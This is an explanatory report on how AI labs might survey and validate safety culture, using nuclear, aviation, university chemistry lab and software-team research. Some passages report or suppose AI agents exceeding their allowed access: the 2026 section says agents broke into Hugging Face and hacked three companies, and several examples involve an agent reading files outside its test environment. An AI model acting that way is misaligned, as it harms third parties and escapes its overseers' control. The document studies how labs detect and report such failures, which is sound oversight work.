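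Asking experts to judge a survey's content is much quicker. Worthington and colleagues collected over 700 questions from 13 existing surveys and sorted them under ten traits of a good safety culture that the International Atomic Energy Agency had defined. Outside specialists then rated from 0 to 100 how well each question measured its trait, and the team dropped those that averaged below 70. FAA representatives rated whether their colleagues could understand and answer the questions. This left 75 questions, which probably cover the subject well, but the ratings don't show that offices with high scores are safer.

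The FAA survey hasn't been validated much further than that. To keep it short, the researchers gave each person only 20 of the 75 questions, two per trait, which left too many gaps in the data for a proper statistical validation. They recommend that everyone answer all the questions next time. The National Academies' *Safety Culture* (2024) says the questions had face validity, meaning that they looked appropriate, but were developed too quickly for extensive testing.

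For AI labs, the nearest equivalent is a survey that the think tank GovAI ran in spring 2023, reported in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that at least matches human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks.) GovAI invited 92 experts from labs, universities and civil society, and 51 responded. They rated 50 statements about what labs should do, such as assess risks before deploying a model or commission outside audits.

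Respondents agreed with nearly every statement. On average, 85.2% supported each one, and only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings were negative. Even the least popular statement, on notifying other labs, had a positive average on the scale from −2 to 2. The list is a good source of survey topics, but the ratings barely help in choosing ten questions out of 50. Respondents from the labs agreed more strongly than academics (an average of 1.54 against 1.16). This doesn't mean that the labs followed the practices, since respondents could agree that a company should do something whether or not their own lab did it. Asking them how often their own lab followed each practice would probably have produced more varied answers.

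A planted test, in which someone introduces a harmless anomaly to see whether staff notice and report it, comes closer to observing the behavior itself. The tester knows how many anomalies were planted, whereas nobody knows the number of real ones, so the tester can also judge how complete the lab's ordinary reports are. A lab can run many of these tests in a few months. If it plants 20 anomalies and staff report 14, the true reporting rate is probably between 46% and 88%, a wide but still informative range. The lab could then check whether teams that score well on the survey also report more of the anomalies. The main limitation is that planted anomalies have no consequences, so an engineer who reports one might not report a real anomaly that would delay a launch.

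Lastly, a lab could have people score old cases without knowing how they ended. For instance, raters could read the internal records of 20 past launches, ten of which later ran into serious trouble, and sort them into a better half and a worse half. They would need to put at least eight of the ten troubled launches in the worse half for the result to be significant at the 5% level. This avoids waiting for new failures and keeps hindsight out of the scoring. Famous disasters are less suitable because raters would recognize them, and investigators have collected far more documents about companies that had an explosion than about those that didn't. Success would show that the warning signs were visible in the lab's records at the time, but a new kind of model might fail without those signs.

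How much validation a survey needs depends on how its results will be used. The 2024 National Academies report repeats an earlier committee's view that survey metrics are "the least important aspect of culture assessment and change", because the main benefit of a survey is the conversations it starts. That view is reasonable for a manager deciding which team to talk to. But if a regulator or an investor wants to rank labs by their scores, the scores need to predict safety performance.

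### Ceiling effects

A survey can also fail when nearly everyone gives the best answer. In the nuclear study, the statements on personal responsibility, such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", averaged 6.54 out of 7. Scores bunched at the top of the scale, known as a ceiling effect, leave little variation to correlate with anything. Personal responsibility was the worst of the nine factors at predicting performance. Morrow and colleagues say this is probably because people judge their own attitudes more favorably than those of their coworkers or their organization.

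A high average isn't always a problem, though, because a factor can still correlate with outcomes if sites differ on it. Decision-making averaged 5.98, yet it had significant correlations with more outcomes than most of the other factors. Sites differed far more on decision-making than on personal responsibility, and they differed most on management commitment. An AI lab that pilots a questionnaire should therefore drop the statements on which all its teams score about the same, even if those statements sound important.

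The FAA survey is for "high-performing aviation organizations", according to its title, and a ceiling effect would be a natural worry there. Some of its statements, such as "Individuals strive to avoid complacency", seem to invite agreement. Worthington and colleagues don't report a ceiling effect, but they also didn't publish averages for the 75 culture questions, so outsiders can't check for one.

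The researchers did report the opposite problem, that people declined to take a side. On some topics, including how the organization finds and resolves problems, neutral answers exceeded 20%, "not applicable" or "don't know" answers exceeded 10%, or both. The researchers suggest that the questions may not have applied to those people, or that they were reluctant to answer truthfully. The version offered to other organizations has six levels of agreement and no neutral option, which may reduce noncommittal answers but won't make anyone more candid.

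Respondents gave an average of 4.33 out of 5 to the statement that the survey was user-friendly, but only 2.67 to the statement that managers would make meaningful improvements based on the results. AI labs could use the second statement in their own surveys. Respondents would be predicting what other people will do, so their scores are less likely to cluster at the top of the scale than scores on a question about their own values, and the lab can check a year later whether they were right.

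### Do the incidents of 2026 supply a base rate?

The 27-year calculation counts only catastrophes. A critic could reply that AI labs now have less severe incidents to study, since in 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models hacked three companies. On this view, the industry already has a known base rate of incidents per lab per year, and researchers should start using it.

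The critic is right that researchers could validate a survey much faster against lesser incidents. If the eight labs had five serious containment failures a year between them, with the same fivefold difference between safe and dangerous labs, they would accumulate 13 failures in less than three years. That would validate the survey only as a predictor of containment failures, but it would be much better than having no outcome at all.

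The public record doesn't yet give an incident rate. Outsiders mostly learn about incidents that a lab detected and chose to reveal, or that a victim reported. Good monitoring and honest disclosure both raise the count, so anyone who tested a culture survey against it might conclude that a good safety culture causes incidents.

Data on exposure is also missing. The nuclear industry counts shutdowns per 7,000 hours of reactor operation and injuries per 200,000 hours of work, but no AI lab appears to publish how many hours its agents run or how many test runs it carries out. If one lab has three incidents in 10 million agent-hours and another has one in 1 million, the second lab's rate is more than three times as high despite its lower count. Labs would also need a common rule for counting incidents. If one faulty test setup lets agents into three companies' systems, it isn't obvious whether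 that is one incident or three.

The absence of catastrophes doesn't settle the matter either. If eight labs went five years without one, we could rule out with 95% confidence only average rates above about 0.075 catastrophes per lab per year. The eight labs in the worked example average 0.06, so that record would not rule out even their rate.

Labs could supply the missing figures without publishing everything. INPO held the nuclear survey data and several of the performance records, and the NRC received the survey data under an agreement signed in 2007. A similar body for AI could collect survey scores, containment failures and agent-hours from every lab and let independent researchers compare them.

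## University chemistry laboratories: surveys built for research settings

On December 29, 2008, Sheharbano Sangji, a research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was working with tert-butyllithium, a chemical that ignites on contact with air, when it spilled and set her clothes on fire. She died about three weeks later, aged 23. Her death and an explosion at Texas Tech University a year later prompted new surveys of safety in university laboratories. These surveys are useful for AI developers because the people who answer them do research, which can involve work no one has done before, such as making a new compound.

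### Authority over safety at UCLA and Texas Tech

In *A review and critique of academic lab safety research*, Ménard and Trant (2020) trace the UCLA fire to failures at several levels. Sangji wore no lab coat and used a plastic syringe instead of a glass one. Her supervisor, Patrick Harran, said he had not trained her to handle chemicals of this kind. A postdoctoral researcher who may have given her some general guidance didn't believe he had ever read the manufacturer's safety instructions. UCLA's safety officers knew that researchers wore protective equipment inconsistently, but they could not impose sanctions. Evans reports in *Just how safe is working in a laboratory?* that prosecutors brought criminal charges against Harran and the university, and that UCLA settled in 2012 by accepting responsibility for the conditions in his laboratory.

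A fifth-year graduate student at Texas Tech lost three fingers and injured an eye on January 7, 2010, when an explosive compound detonated as he stirred it. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, the two principal investigators (PIs), the professors in charge of the research, had set a limit of 100 milligrams per batch but had told only some of the students, and only orally. None of the students the Board interviewed knew of a strict limit, and they thought 200 to 300 milligrams was acceptable.

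The injured student and a first-year colleague needed enough of the compound for several tests and worried that separate batches would differ, so they made about 10 grams at once, a hundred times the limit. They didn't consult the PIs, and no written rule required them to. They had found that small amounts did not explode on impact when wet, and assumed that this would hold for 10 grams. An AI team makes the same kind of assumption when it tests a safeguard on ten agents and then starts a thousand.

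The Chemical Safety Board described the research groups as "fiefdoms" whose professors nominally had superiors but in practice did much as they liked. Some principal investigators saw reports of safety violations as "building a case" against them, and said they could not "babysit" their students. Texas Tech's safety office often found violations in the chemistry laboratories, and often nobody fixed them. The office couldn't shut a laboratory. It reported to the vice president for administration and finance, and had no direct line to anyone who could make a professor comply. After the explosion, the university moved the office under the vice president for research, who controls internal research money.

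The university required advance approval for some research. The agreements that funded the project required it for work with human subjects, laboratory animals and recombinant DNA, but not for making explosives. An assessor should check which experiments a review process covers, because even a thorough process can exclude a lab's most dangerous work.

The same research groups had two near misses about three years earlier. In one, a reaction began to bang loudly and the frightened student fled. In the other, a student mixed up units of measurement and made 30 grams of a known explosive. The PI found out at a group meeting and immediately divided it into smaller quantities. Nobody reported the 30 grams outside the groups, so a university count of near misses would not have included it. The student who lost his fingers in 2010 had watched the PI do this, so he had seen that large batches were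 dangerous. A written limit on batch size might have helped him more than the memory of that incident did.

### What laboratory scientists said about their own safety

UCLA set up a Center for Laboratory Safety in 2011. A year later the center commissioned the first international survey of laboratory scientists, with help from BioRAFT, a safety software company, and Nature Publishing Group. Scientific American's *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks* reports that about 2,400 people responded, mostly in the United States and Britain. The organizers had emailed scientists registered on Nature's website and encouraged research leaders to forward the survey to their staff, so the sample was not random. Some safety experts also thought the survey's nearly 100 questions were too unfocused to support definite conclusions.

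About 86% of respondents believed their laboratories were safe places to work, but just under half had been injured at work. Most injuries were minor, such as cuts and needle pricks, but 30% of respondents had witnessed at least one that needed medical attention. More than a quarter of junior researchers had been injured and never reported it to their supervisor. Only 60% of respondents had received training on the specific hazards they worked with.

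People can reasonably call a laboratory safe after cutting a finger there, so the 86% figure isn't necessarily wrong. But it is little help to anyone trying to improve a laboratory. The questions about training and unreported injuries are much more informative because they concern whether specific events happened.

Imke Schroeder of UCLA and her colleagues later analyzed the American responses separately. Their press release, *Survey results link role of principal investigators to lab safety* (2015), concentrates on junior researchers in universities. Among those who said their principal investigator (PI) did not actively support safety, 72% had experienced or witnessed three or more major injuries, compared with 36% of those whose PI actively checked on safety. Schroeder said the relationship was "not necessarily causal". The same people described both the PI and the injuries, and someone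 who has seen colleagues get hurt may judge the PI more harshly. Both percentages are also hard to reconcile with the 30% of all respondents who had seen even one major injury. They may apply to a smaller group than the release implies, which makes the size of the difference less believable than its direction.

A more recent survey, *From Survey to Action* (2026), covers one university with more than 60,000 students. A council of faculty, staff, safety officials and one graduate student wrote the questions and did not pilot them on a separate group. The analysis covers the 245 people, out of 1,340, who said they currently worked in a laboratory. Of these 245, 40% were faculty and 35% were graduate students.

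In one survey, 96% of respondents described their laboratory as safe, although 52% classified it as moderate or high risk. The researchers suggest that staff have come to see risk as normal. Another possible explanation is that the work is dangerous but the laboratories are well run, and the survey included no injury or inspection data that could separate the two. The researchers found no significant association between feeling safe and experience, working hours or training, but this may only be a ceiling effect, since nearly everyone reported feeling safe. Answers varied more when they asked whether the laboratory documents near misses (68% said it does), and a safety office could check those answers against the files.

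### Missing accident data and untested remedies

Ménard and Trant, who reviewed the research on university laboratories, concluded that the field was "operating completely in the dark". As far as they could find, nobody compiles the number of accidents in these laboratories each year. The one large study across institutions covered 574 accidents in Colorado between 1966 and 1984. Most happened in teaching laboratories, and many involved techniques now obsolete, such as drawing liquid into a pipette by mouth. Internal records would not supply the missing numbers, because in the studies they reviewed, 25% to 38% of laboratory staff had had an accident or injury that they didn't report to their supervisor.

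Ménard and Trant found no research that tested whether scientists with better attitudes to safety also behave more safely. University laboratories, unlike nuclear plants, have plenty of accidents to validate a survey against, but nobody counts them consistently. Less serious incidents at AI labs aren't counted consistently either.

They were just as critical of research on how to improve safety. Studies of safety training rarely had a control group and often introduced several changes at once, so nobody could tell which change had worked. One study of specific training sessions found that students reported better knowledge and attitudes, but it found no change in their behavior. An AI lab's survey scores could likewise rise after training without any change in how its staff behave.

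Inspection records could serve as a criterion that doesn't depend on self-report. Susan Silbey, who warned against treating culture as something to install, led a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to track safety culture through seven years of these records. A laboratory can tidy up for an inspector, but the people being judged don't fill in the form themselves.

### Which conditions AI labs share

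The most important similarity between university chemistry labs and frontier AI developers is that both do novel work. The Chemical Safety Board noted that chemical plants often make a few products within well-defined limits, while two students under one principal investigator may face quite different hazards. A survey can include a question about who thought through the hazards before an experiment started, even if the experiment was completely new and had no procedure yet.

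Team leads at AI labs probably also have a lot of autonomy, but AI labs are companies, and an executive can stop a project much more easily than a dean can overrule a tenured professor. Industrial laboratories may therefore be a better guide to what AI labs could achieve. In the study by Schroeder's team, 43% of industrial researchers said they assessed risks, compared with 18% in universities. Evans reports that executives from Dow, DuPont and Corning have claimed that researchers are 11 times more likely to get hurt in academic laboratories than in industrial ones, though these executives had an interest in saying so.

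Researchers gain prestige from results in both university chemistry laboratories and frontier AI companies. In the study by Schroeder's team, 23% of researchers believed that safety regulations impeded scientific discovery. A researcher who wants to publish first, or to have the best current model, has a reason to postpone a hazard review.

Unwritten rules are unreliable when staff stay only a short time. AIChE's *Translating Industrial Lab Safety Practices to Academia* describes academic researchers as coming and going with their degrees or projects, and often working independently. The principal investigators at Texas Tech assumed that senior students would tell new ones about the 100-milligram limit. AI labs that hire quickly, or move people between teams every few months, are likely to lose unwritten rules in the same way.

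Sangji and the student at Texas Tech were handling the chemicals that injured them, whereas an AI lab's systems can harm people elsewhere. A chemist usually notices when something goes wrong, but an engineer who starts a group of AI agents may not learn that they have harmed another company until that company complains. Questions about protective equipment therefore have no direct equivalent at an AI lab, and injuries to staff can't serve as a criterion.

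### Questions about hazard review and team leads

The University of Maryland's *Research Safety Results by Expectation* (2021) lists the statements from a survey of the university's principal investigators and researchers. Several concern what happens before an experiment, and an AI lab could adapt them fairly easily. The last row below has no counterpart in Maryland's list and comes from the Texas Tech findings. The statements for AI staff are illustrations and have not been tested.

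| What the original covers | Possible statement for AI lab staff | How the answer could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the PI reviews a researcher's procedures for hazards | "Before my last experiment, my team lead went through the plan and asked what could go wrong." | The lead may understand the hazard no better than the researcher does |
| Whether the laboratory documents a risk assessment for new procedures and when hazards change | "The last time we tried a new kind of experiment, or a much larger version of an old one, we wrote a hazard review first." | A team can fill in the form after it has decided to go ahead |
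| Whether new materials or procedures need prior approval | "I know which experiments need approval from someone outside my team." | Staff may feel sure and be wrong, like the students who thought 300 milligrams was acceptable |
| Whether the safety office can stop work | "The safety team can stop one of our experiments even if my team lead objects." | The safety team may have this authority on paper and never use it |

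An assessor can quickly check three of the four statements by comparing the date on a hazard review with the experiment's start date, asking respondents to name two experiments that need approval, and asking when the safety team last stopped an experiment. The statement about the team lead is harder to verify because a useful conversation may leave no record.

In the 2012 survey, almost two-thirds of British scientists used their organization's approved form for risk assessment, compared with a quarter of Americans. More than half of the Americans assessed risk "informally". The difference is partly due to British law, which requires risk assessments. The law has clearly changed the paperwork, but a completed form doesn't prove that the assessment was careful, and without accident data nobody can say how much the law has changed the risk.

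An AI lab that runs hundreds of experiments a day can't write a full review for each. It needs a threshold for when to require one, such as the first use of a new tool, access to the internet or a tenfold increase in the number of agents. After the Texas Tech explosion, an outside board recommended a maximum of 500 milligrams, because the US Navy had determined that this amount could injure someone, but not permanently. The principal investigators then chose 50 milligrams for their own laboratories. AI labs have no comparable measurements of how much harm a given number of agents can do, so their thresholds would rest more on judgment.

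### The gap between senior and junior answers

In the 2012 survey, senior scientists described safety noticeably more favorably than junior scientists did. Scientific American reports the figures on working alone and on safety as the top priority, and Evans reports the figures on safety measures.

| What respondents said | Senior | Junior | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate safety measures are in place | 94% | 69% | 25 |
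| Safety takes precedence over all other laboratory priorities | 36% | 12% | 24 |
| People work alone in the laboratory every day | 26% | 40% | 14 |

The gap can itself be an indicator. Maryland calculated it for each statement that both groups answered, and divided the results into four bands, from 10 points or less to more than 20. A lab can see that its managers and staff disagree without knowing what a good score is or having had an accident. The gap also removes one kind of bias, because if everyone flatters the company by the same amount, both percentages rise and the gap stays the same.

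Junior staff are often better placed to know what happens in the laboratory. More than half of the junior scientists spent over 40 hours a week at the bench, compared with a fifth of the senior ones. At the university in *From Survey to Action*, faculty made up 72% of those who spent fewer than ten hours a week in the laboratory. Research leads at an AI lab may likewise spend their days in meetings while other people run the experiments.

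Surveys sent only to supervisors can't show whether students see safety differently. For *Toward Improved Safety Culture in Academic and Industrial Chemical Laboratories* (2022), Ezenwa, Talpade and colleagues sent questionnaires to about 150 principal investigators, asked for one reply per laboratory and received 31. About 70% of respondents reported a standard safety review for new or modified setups. Their students might have given a lower figure. *Safety climate in university laboratories. Part II* (2023), a study of European universities, found that supervisors rated both safety and management's commitment to it more highly than others did, and concluded that surveys aimed at supervisors are unrepresentative.

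However, a small gap can be falsely reassuring, because leads and staff may underestimate the risk equally. Bechtold (2018) reports in *What Affects Researchers' Risk Perception in Academic Labs?* that, according to Schroeder, more than half of the academic researchers in the 2012 survey underestimated their risk. At Texas Tech, several people in the laboratory relied on ordinary glasses for eye protection, and the PIs made similar choices about their own equipment, so a question about whether the group's eye protection was adequate might have shown no gap.

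Fear can also narrow the gap between leads' and staff's answers. Suppose 90% of team leads and 60% of their staff would honestly say that hazard reviews happen before experiments, a gap of 30 points. If half of the other 40% of staff give the favorable answer out of fear, the staff figure rises to 80% and the gap shrinks to 10 points. That would move the lab from Maryland's widest band to its narrowest.

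A large gap can also have an innocent cause. The published results of the 2012 survey compare all senior respondents with all junior respondents, who may have worked in different laboratories, and this could explain some of the 14-point difference on working alone. In an AI lab, leads may know about a review that took place above their team's level and that their staff never saw. That would be a communication failure worth fixing, but less serious than a missing review.

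Small samples are probably the biggest practical problem. Suppose a lab surveys 10 leads and 60 staff, and 90% of leads and 70% of staff answer favorably. The gap is 20 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −2 to 42. With 40 leads and 240 staff, it narrows to about 9 to 31. Maryland's bands are five points wide in the middle, which is too narrow for either sample size. Calculating the gap within a single team would also expose the lead's answer, so a lab should pool its teams.

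If leads and their staff give very different answers about hazard reviews, the lab can check whose answers are closer to the truth by picking 20 recent experiments at random and looking for a review dated before each one started.

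## Software teams: the Westrum and psychological safety questionnaires

Many people at AI labs are software engineers, so surveys of software teams should suit them better than surveys of refinery operators or chemists. Two short questionnaires are well known in the software industry. The Westrum questionnaire measures how a team handles information and bad news, and the psychological safety questionnaire measures whether people feel able to speak up. Software companies use both mainly to improve performance, so an AI lab would need to find out whether the answers are also related to hazards.

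### Westrum's three types of organization

The sociologist Ron Westrum studied human factors in accidents, including those in aviation and health care. According to IT Revolution's *Westrum's Organizational Model in Tech Orgs*, he divided organizations into three types in 1988. In a pathological organization, people are afraid and hoard information or distort it to make themselves look better. In a bureaucratic organization, departments protect their turf and insist on their own rules. In a generative organization, people put the mission first.

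Westrum thought the differences came from the top. In *A Typology of Organisational Cultures*, he argued that staff respond to whatever preoccupies their leaders, whether that is personal needs, departmental turf or the mission. The types differ most visibly when something goes wrong:

| | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who bring bad news | Managers punish them | Managers neglect them | Managers train them to do it |
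| Responsibility | People shirk it | People keep to a narrow area | People share the risks |
| Links between departments | Managers discourage them | Managers tolerate them | Managers encourage them |
| After a failure | A search for a scapegoat | A search for justice | An inquiry into the causes |
| New ideas | Managers crush them | They cause problems | Teams put them into practice |

Suppose an engineer at an AI lab reports that an agent read files outside its test environment. A pathological lab would tell her not to put it in writing. A bureaucratic lab would have her fill out a form that nobody would read. A generative lab would find out how the agent got access. The same lab could easily respond in all three ways, depending on the department.

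Westrum had case studies and some systematic research linking how organizations handle information to error reporting and safety, but he wrote that the relationship needed more exploration before anyone could call it definitive.

### DORA's six statements

DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment) is a research program on software teams that has been part of Google Cloud since 2018. It turned Westrum's typology into six statements, which DORA's *Generative organizational culture* lists. In paraphrase, they are:

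- My team actively looks for information.
- Nobody punishes people for reporting failures or other bad news.
- My team shares responsibilities.
- My team encourages and rewards work with people in other functions.
- My team treats failures mainly as chances to improve the system.
- My team welcomes new ideas.

Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the average of the six ratings is the team's culture score. DORA recommends presenting the statements together without a title or labels, and describes them as highly valid and reliable.

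Averaging can hide a low score on the statement about bad news, which is the answer an AI lab needs most. A team that gives that statement 1 and the other five 7 still averages 6 out of 7. A lab should therefore report the score for that statement separately.

The statement about bad news can also miss organizations that ignore warnings. In Westrum's typology, a bureaucratic organization neglects people who bring bad news but doesn't punish them, so its staff could truthfully give the statement a 7. Agreement is also the good answer to all six statements, so someone who agrees with everything gets a perfect score, unlike in the Baker Panel's survey.

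### Why software delivery is a poor criterion

DORA reports that a generative culture predicts both software delivery and the performance of the whole organization, though its page on the subject gives no effect sizes. The most recent annual report is DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), which used survey responses from nearly 5,000 technology professionals around the world, collected in June and July 2025, and more than 100 hours of qualitative data. There will be no 2026 edition. Circei (2026), in *DORA Is Pausing the Survey*, writes that DORA announced in early September that it would skip this year's survey and was moving toward qualitative and observational research. (Circei runs a company that sells engineering metrics, and tells readers to discount his views accordingly.)

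The 2025 report measures delivery in two parts. Throughput covers how often a team deploys changes, how long a change takes to reach users, and how quickly the team recovers from a failed deployment. Instability covers the share of deployments that need immediate intervention and the share that are unplanned fixes after an incident.

Throughput is an odd criterion for safety culture, because speed is one of the goals that safety competes with. A survey that predicts fast releases might give its best scores to the labs least willing to delay a release. Instability is closer to what an AI lab worries about, and either measure can improve while the other worsens. In the 2025 report, teams that used more AI had higher throughput and higher instability, which a single score for "delivery performance" would obscure.

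DORA's approach also assumes that teams can undo their failures. In the report's foreword, Gene Kim, a founder of the program, recalls its 2013 finding that reliability seemed to require smaller and far more frequent deployments. That makes sense for a website, where a team can reverse a bad change within minutes, but a lab can't reverse the theft of a model's weights, or an agent's intrusion into another company, by restoring an earlier version. Frequent small deployments are also close to the iterative deployment that Robinson objected to at OpenAI.

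Many of the report's other outcomes, such as team performance and individual effectiveness, are respondents' own ratings. People who are happy at work tend to rate everything more favorably, which can create a correlation between otherwise unrelated answers. Suppose mood accounts for 30% of the variation in people's answers about culture and 30% in their answers about delivery, with no other connection between the two. The correlation would be .30, about as high as most of the nuclear survey's significant correlations with the next year's plant records.

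Other software surveys are also limited by their reliance on self-report. The software company Atlassian surveyed 1,155 developers and 405 technology leaders in 2026, and cautioned that its results reflect reported experience, not system data such as deployment frequency. IT Masters Mag's *Atlassian* reports that the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Only system data could show whether the real savings fell or developers became better at estimating them.

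An AI lab can avoid much of this problem by using logs to measure outcomes. If it also has to ask people about outcomes, it can ask half of each team about culture and the other half about outcomes. One person's mood then can't affect both sets of answers, although a mood the whole team shares still can.

DORA's published results are also a weak benchmark. The 2025 report sorted teams into seven profiles, such as "harmonious high-achievers". The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) called the broader measures "squishy" and pointed out that the groups change from year to year. A lab would learn more by comparing its own teams with each other, or by repeating the same questions over time.

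### Psychological safety and Google's Project Aristotle

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or disagreeing with the boss, without suffering for it. Amy Edmondson published a seven-item scale for it in 1999. Three items describe a bad team, one that holds mistakes against people, rejects people for being different, or makes it hard to ask for help. The other four describe a team where people can raise tough problems and safely take risks, nobody would deliberately undermine a colleague's work, and colleagues value each person's skills.

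Google made psychological safety famous in the software industry through Project Aristotle, a two-year study of about 180 of its own teams. According to DORA, the study found that high-performing teams need trust and psychological safety, meaningful work, and clarity. DORA's 2019 report found that psychological safety predicted software delivery, organizational performance, and productivity. The outcome in both studies was performance, so neither shows that teams with high scores control hazards better.

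There is better evidence that psychological safety affects whether people speak up. *Organizational inaction sustains destructive leadership in healthcare* cites meta-analyses that link it to voicing concerns and to learning. Reporting is the first step in controlling many hazards, so an AI lab has good reason to measure psychological safety. But the same paper distinguishes an organization's capacity to recognize a problem from its capacity to intervene. The paper is about abusive leaders in hospitals, but the distinction fits AI labs well. A "paralyzed" lab would recognize a dangerous flaw but launch the model anyway, and its staff could still honestly report that they felt safe raising it.

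A team may also fail to recognize the hazard. Engineers who trust one another completely can still share the same wrong belief about what a model can do, and then none of them has a doubt to raise. At Texas Tech, for example, both students believed that the wet explosive was safe.

A lab can look for a team's shared blind spots more directly than with a psychological safety score. Before an experiment, each team member and someone from another team separately list the ways it could go wrong. If all eight members of a team list the same two hazards, and the outsider lists four more that the team accepts as serious, the team has a blind spot even if its members speak freely. However, the outsider may share the team's assumptions, especially if they trained in the same field.

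Who takes part matters for the same reason. Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022), in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, interviewed eight people who dealt with potential harms from AI systems. One said that the team usually left a designer out of discussions of hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title". Psychological safety among the people in those discussions would not have helped the designer, since he was usually absent.

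### Questions about reporting model surprises

The five items below adapt DORA's and Edmondson's survey items to AI labs. They are untested illustrations. A "model surprise" means safety-relevant model behavior that the staff responsible did not expect. A lab would need to print that definition on the survey.

- **"Think of the last person on your team who reported a model surprise. Did managers and colleagues mostly thank, ignore or blame that person?"** DORA's statement about bad news can't distinguish a report that managers ignored from one they welcomed, so this version gives each of Westrum's types its own answer. It also asks about a real event. Respondents need a further option, "I don't know of any report", because a team in which everyone chooses it may have well-behaved models or very quiet staff.
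- **"After our last model surprise, we changed a test, a safeguard or a procedure."** In the original, the team improves "the system". Engineers could take that to mean the model's performance, so this version names changes that bear on safety. An assessor can ask what the change was.
- **"When the safety team asks about one of our models, we tell it everything we know."** This replaces the general statement about working with other functions. An engineer told Martelaro and colleagues that others might not share all the details with a safety team because they thought the system engineers were not "technical enough". A team can work closely with its product managers and still do this.
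- **"I could ask to delay a launch on safety grounds without harming my standing."** Edmondson's item says that it is safe to take a risk on the team. She means a social risk, but an engineer could read it as permission to take risks with the model, and then a reckless team would score well.
- **"If I left a safeguard off by mistake, I might keep it to myself."** The original asks whether the team holds mistakes against people. This version names a mistake that matters for containment, and here disagreement is the good answer.

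The list leaves out DORA's statement about welcoming new ideas. AI labs already welcome them, and enthusiasm for untried methods could be part of the hazard.

Thanking people is harder to get right than it looks from the first question. Martelaro and colleagues heard of a company that paid employees a bonus if they had warned of a possible failure and it then happened. Employees got nothing if the company acted on their warning in time to prevent the failure. An AI lab should reward useful reports whether or not harm follows.

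Surveys can also measure willingness to report with a short scenario. For example, an agent reads a file outside its assigned folder during a test and then completes the task with a good score, and respondents choose whether they would report it, mention it to a colleague or carry on. The lab could randomly give half of them a version in which the launch is tomorrow and the other half a version in which it is two months away. If 60% of the first group and 80% of the second would report it, with 100 people in each, the 20-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 32 points. Nobody sees both versions, so respondents can't easily tell that the lab is measuring the effect of launch pressure. What people say they would do in a scenario may still differ from what they do at work.

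Evidence for an item's original wording doesn't automatically apply to a rewritten version, which is why DORA advises making only minor changes. Psych Safety, a website that offers adapted versions of Edmondson's items, says its questions are not a validated scale and recommends the unmodified original for research. A lab could ask all 13 original items and add the five new ones, which would still take only a few minutes. Health care has a precedent for combining scales. *Psychological Safety Culture Survey* (Sexton, 2025) describes a questionnaire that combines teamwork climate, safety climate, readiness for improvement and local leadership.

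### How researchers build a new questionnaire

Turning illustrations like these into a proper instrument takes much more work. Akben and Coyne (2026), in *Measuring AI Leadership*, follow the usual steps to build a scale for what they call "AI-native organizations". They first defined 36 kinds of leadership behavior, such as disclosing the use of AI and supporting dissent about its output, then wrote five items for each, 180 in all.

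Paid raters with doctorates then compared each item with its intended definition and with definitions of similar concepts. An item passed if it fitted its own definition well and clearly better than the others, and 174 of the 180 did. Akben and Coyne then gave the items to working leaders and kept 590 responses after removing careless ones, such as those with 30 or more identical answers in a row. They used factor analysis to help choose the best three items for each behavior, and tested the remaining 108 items on 601 other leaders.

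An AI lab could copy the early steps with little effort. The later ones need over a thousand respondents, and most labs couldn't find that many without surveying their entire staff. Engineers at ordinary software companies could stand in for lab staff to test whether the wording is clear, but few of them will have reported a model surprise.

The finished scale would measure how leaders manage the adoption of AI in everyday work, not safety culture at a frontier developer, which concerns whether a company that builds powerful models controls their hazards. One of the 36 behaviors is acting decisively but provisionally when AI makes the outcome uncertain. This may serve a manager well when choosing an AI tool for the sales department, but the right decision before launching a dangerous model could be to wait.

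Its validation also has familiar weaknesses. Akben and Coyne measured the outcomes, which included decision speed, AI adoption, and AI security and risk management, in the same survey as the leadership behaviors. All the respondents in the validation samples were leaders, who often answer more favorably than their staff. Akben and Coyne also haven't published the items' wording, so outsiders can't adapt them as they can DORA's.

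### Counting what happens after an incident

Software teams also write blameless postmortems, in which they record how an incident happened and what to change, without looking for a culprit. DORA recommends this practice because people who don't fear blame are more willing to reveal problems. If a team writes postmortems routinely, an assessor can compare them with what staff claim about learning from failure.

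Three measures are easy to calculate. Suppose a lab records 40 incidents in a year and reviews 30 of them (75%). The reviews list 90 actions, and staff finish 63 by the agreed date (70%). In nine of the 30 reviews, the main cause is one that an earlier review had identified, a repeat rate of 30%.

The repeat rate is probably the most informative, because it shows whether earlier fixes worked. It is also the easiest to change by relabeling causes. Calling every cause "human error" makes nearly everything a repeat, while describing each cause in enough detail leaves no repeats. The lab should set a list of causes in advance and have someone outside the team assign causes from it.

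The other two counts depend on what the lab includes. It can raise the share of incidents reviewed by not counting small ones as incidents. It can close more actions by choosing easy ones, such as reminding staff to be careful, so an assessor should separately count actions that change a permission, a monitor or a test. More recorded incidents could also be a good sign, since Edmondson found that hospital teams with a better climate reported more errors.

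A blameless review at an AI lab can blame the model instead of examining staff decisions, a problem that rarely arises in ordinary software reviews. A review that ends with "the model behaved unexpectedly" blames no staff, but it also omits who gave the agent internet access, why monitoring was off and who approved the test. Assessors could read a sample of reviews and count how many identify at least one decision that people at the lab could have made differently. Reviewers can give the role of the person who made each decision, such as launch approver, without naming them, though in a small lab everyone will know who it was.

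## OpenAI's exit agreements and staff equity: bias in surveys of AI lab employees

Surveys are only useful if people answer candidly, and staff at AI labs have unusually strong reasons to be careful about what they say. The best-documented reason is the exit agreements that OpenAI gave departing employees until 2024.

### The 2024 exit agreements

On May 17, 2024, Vox (2024) published Kelsey Piper's report on OpenAI's exit agreement, and Willison (2024) quotes the report's central passage. The agreement forbade former employees from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even acknowledging that it existed was a violation. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity (the shares they had already earned), which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars per person.

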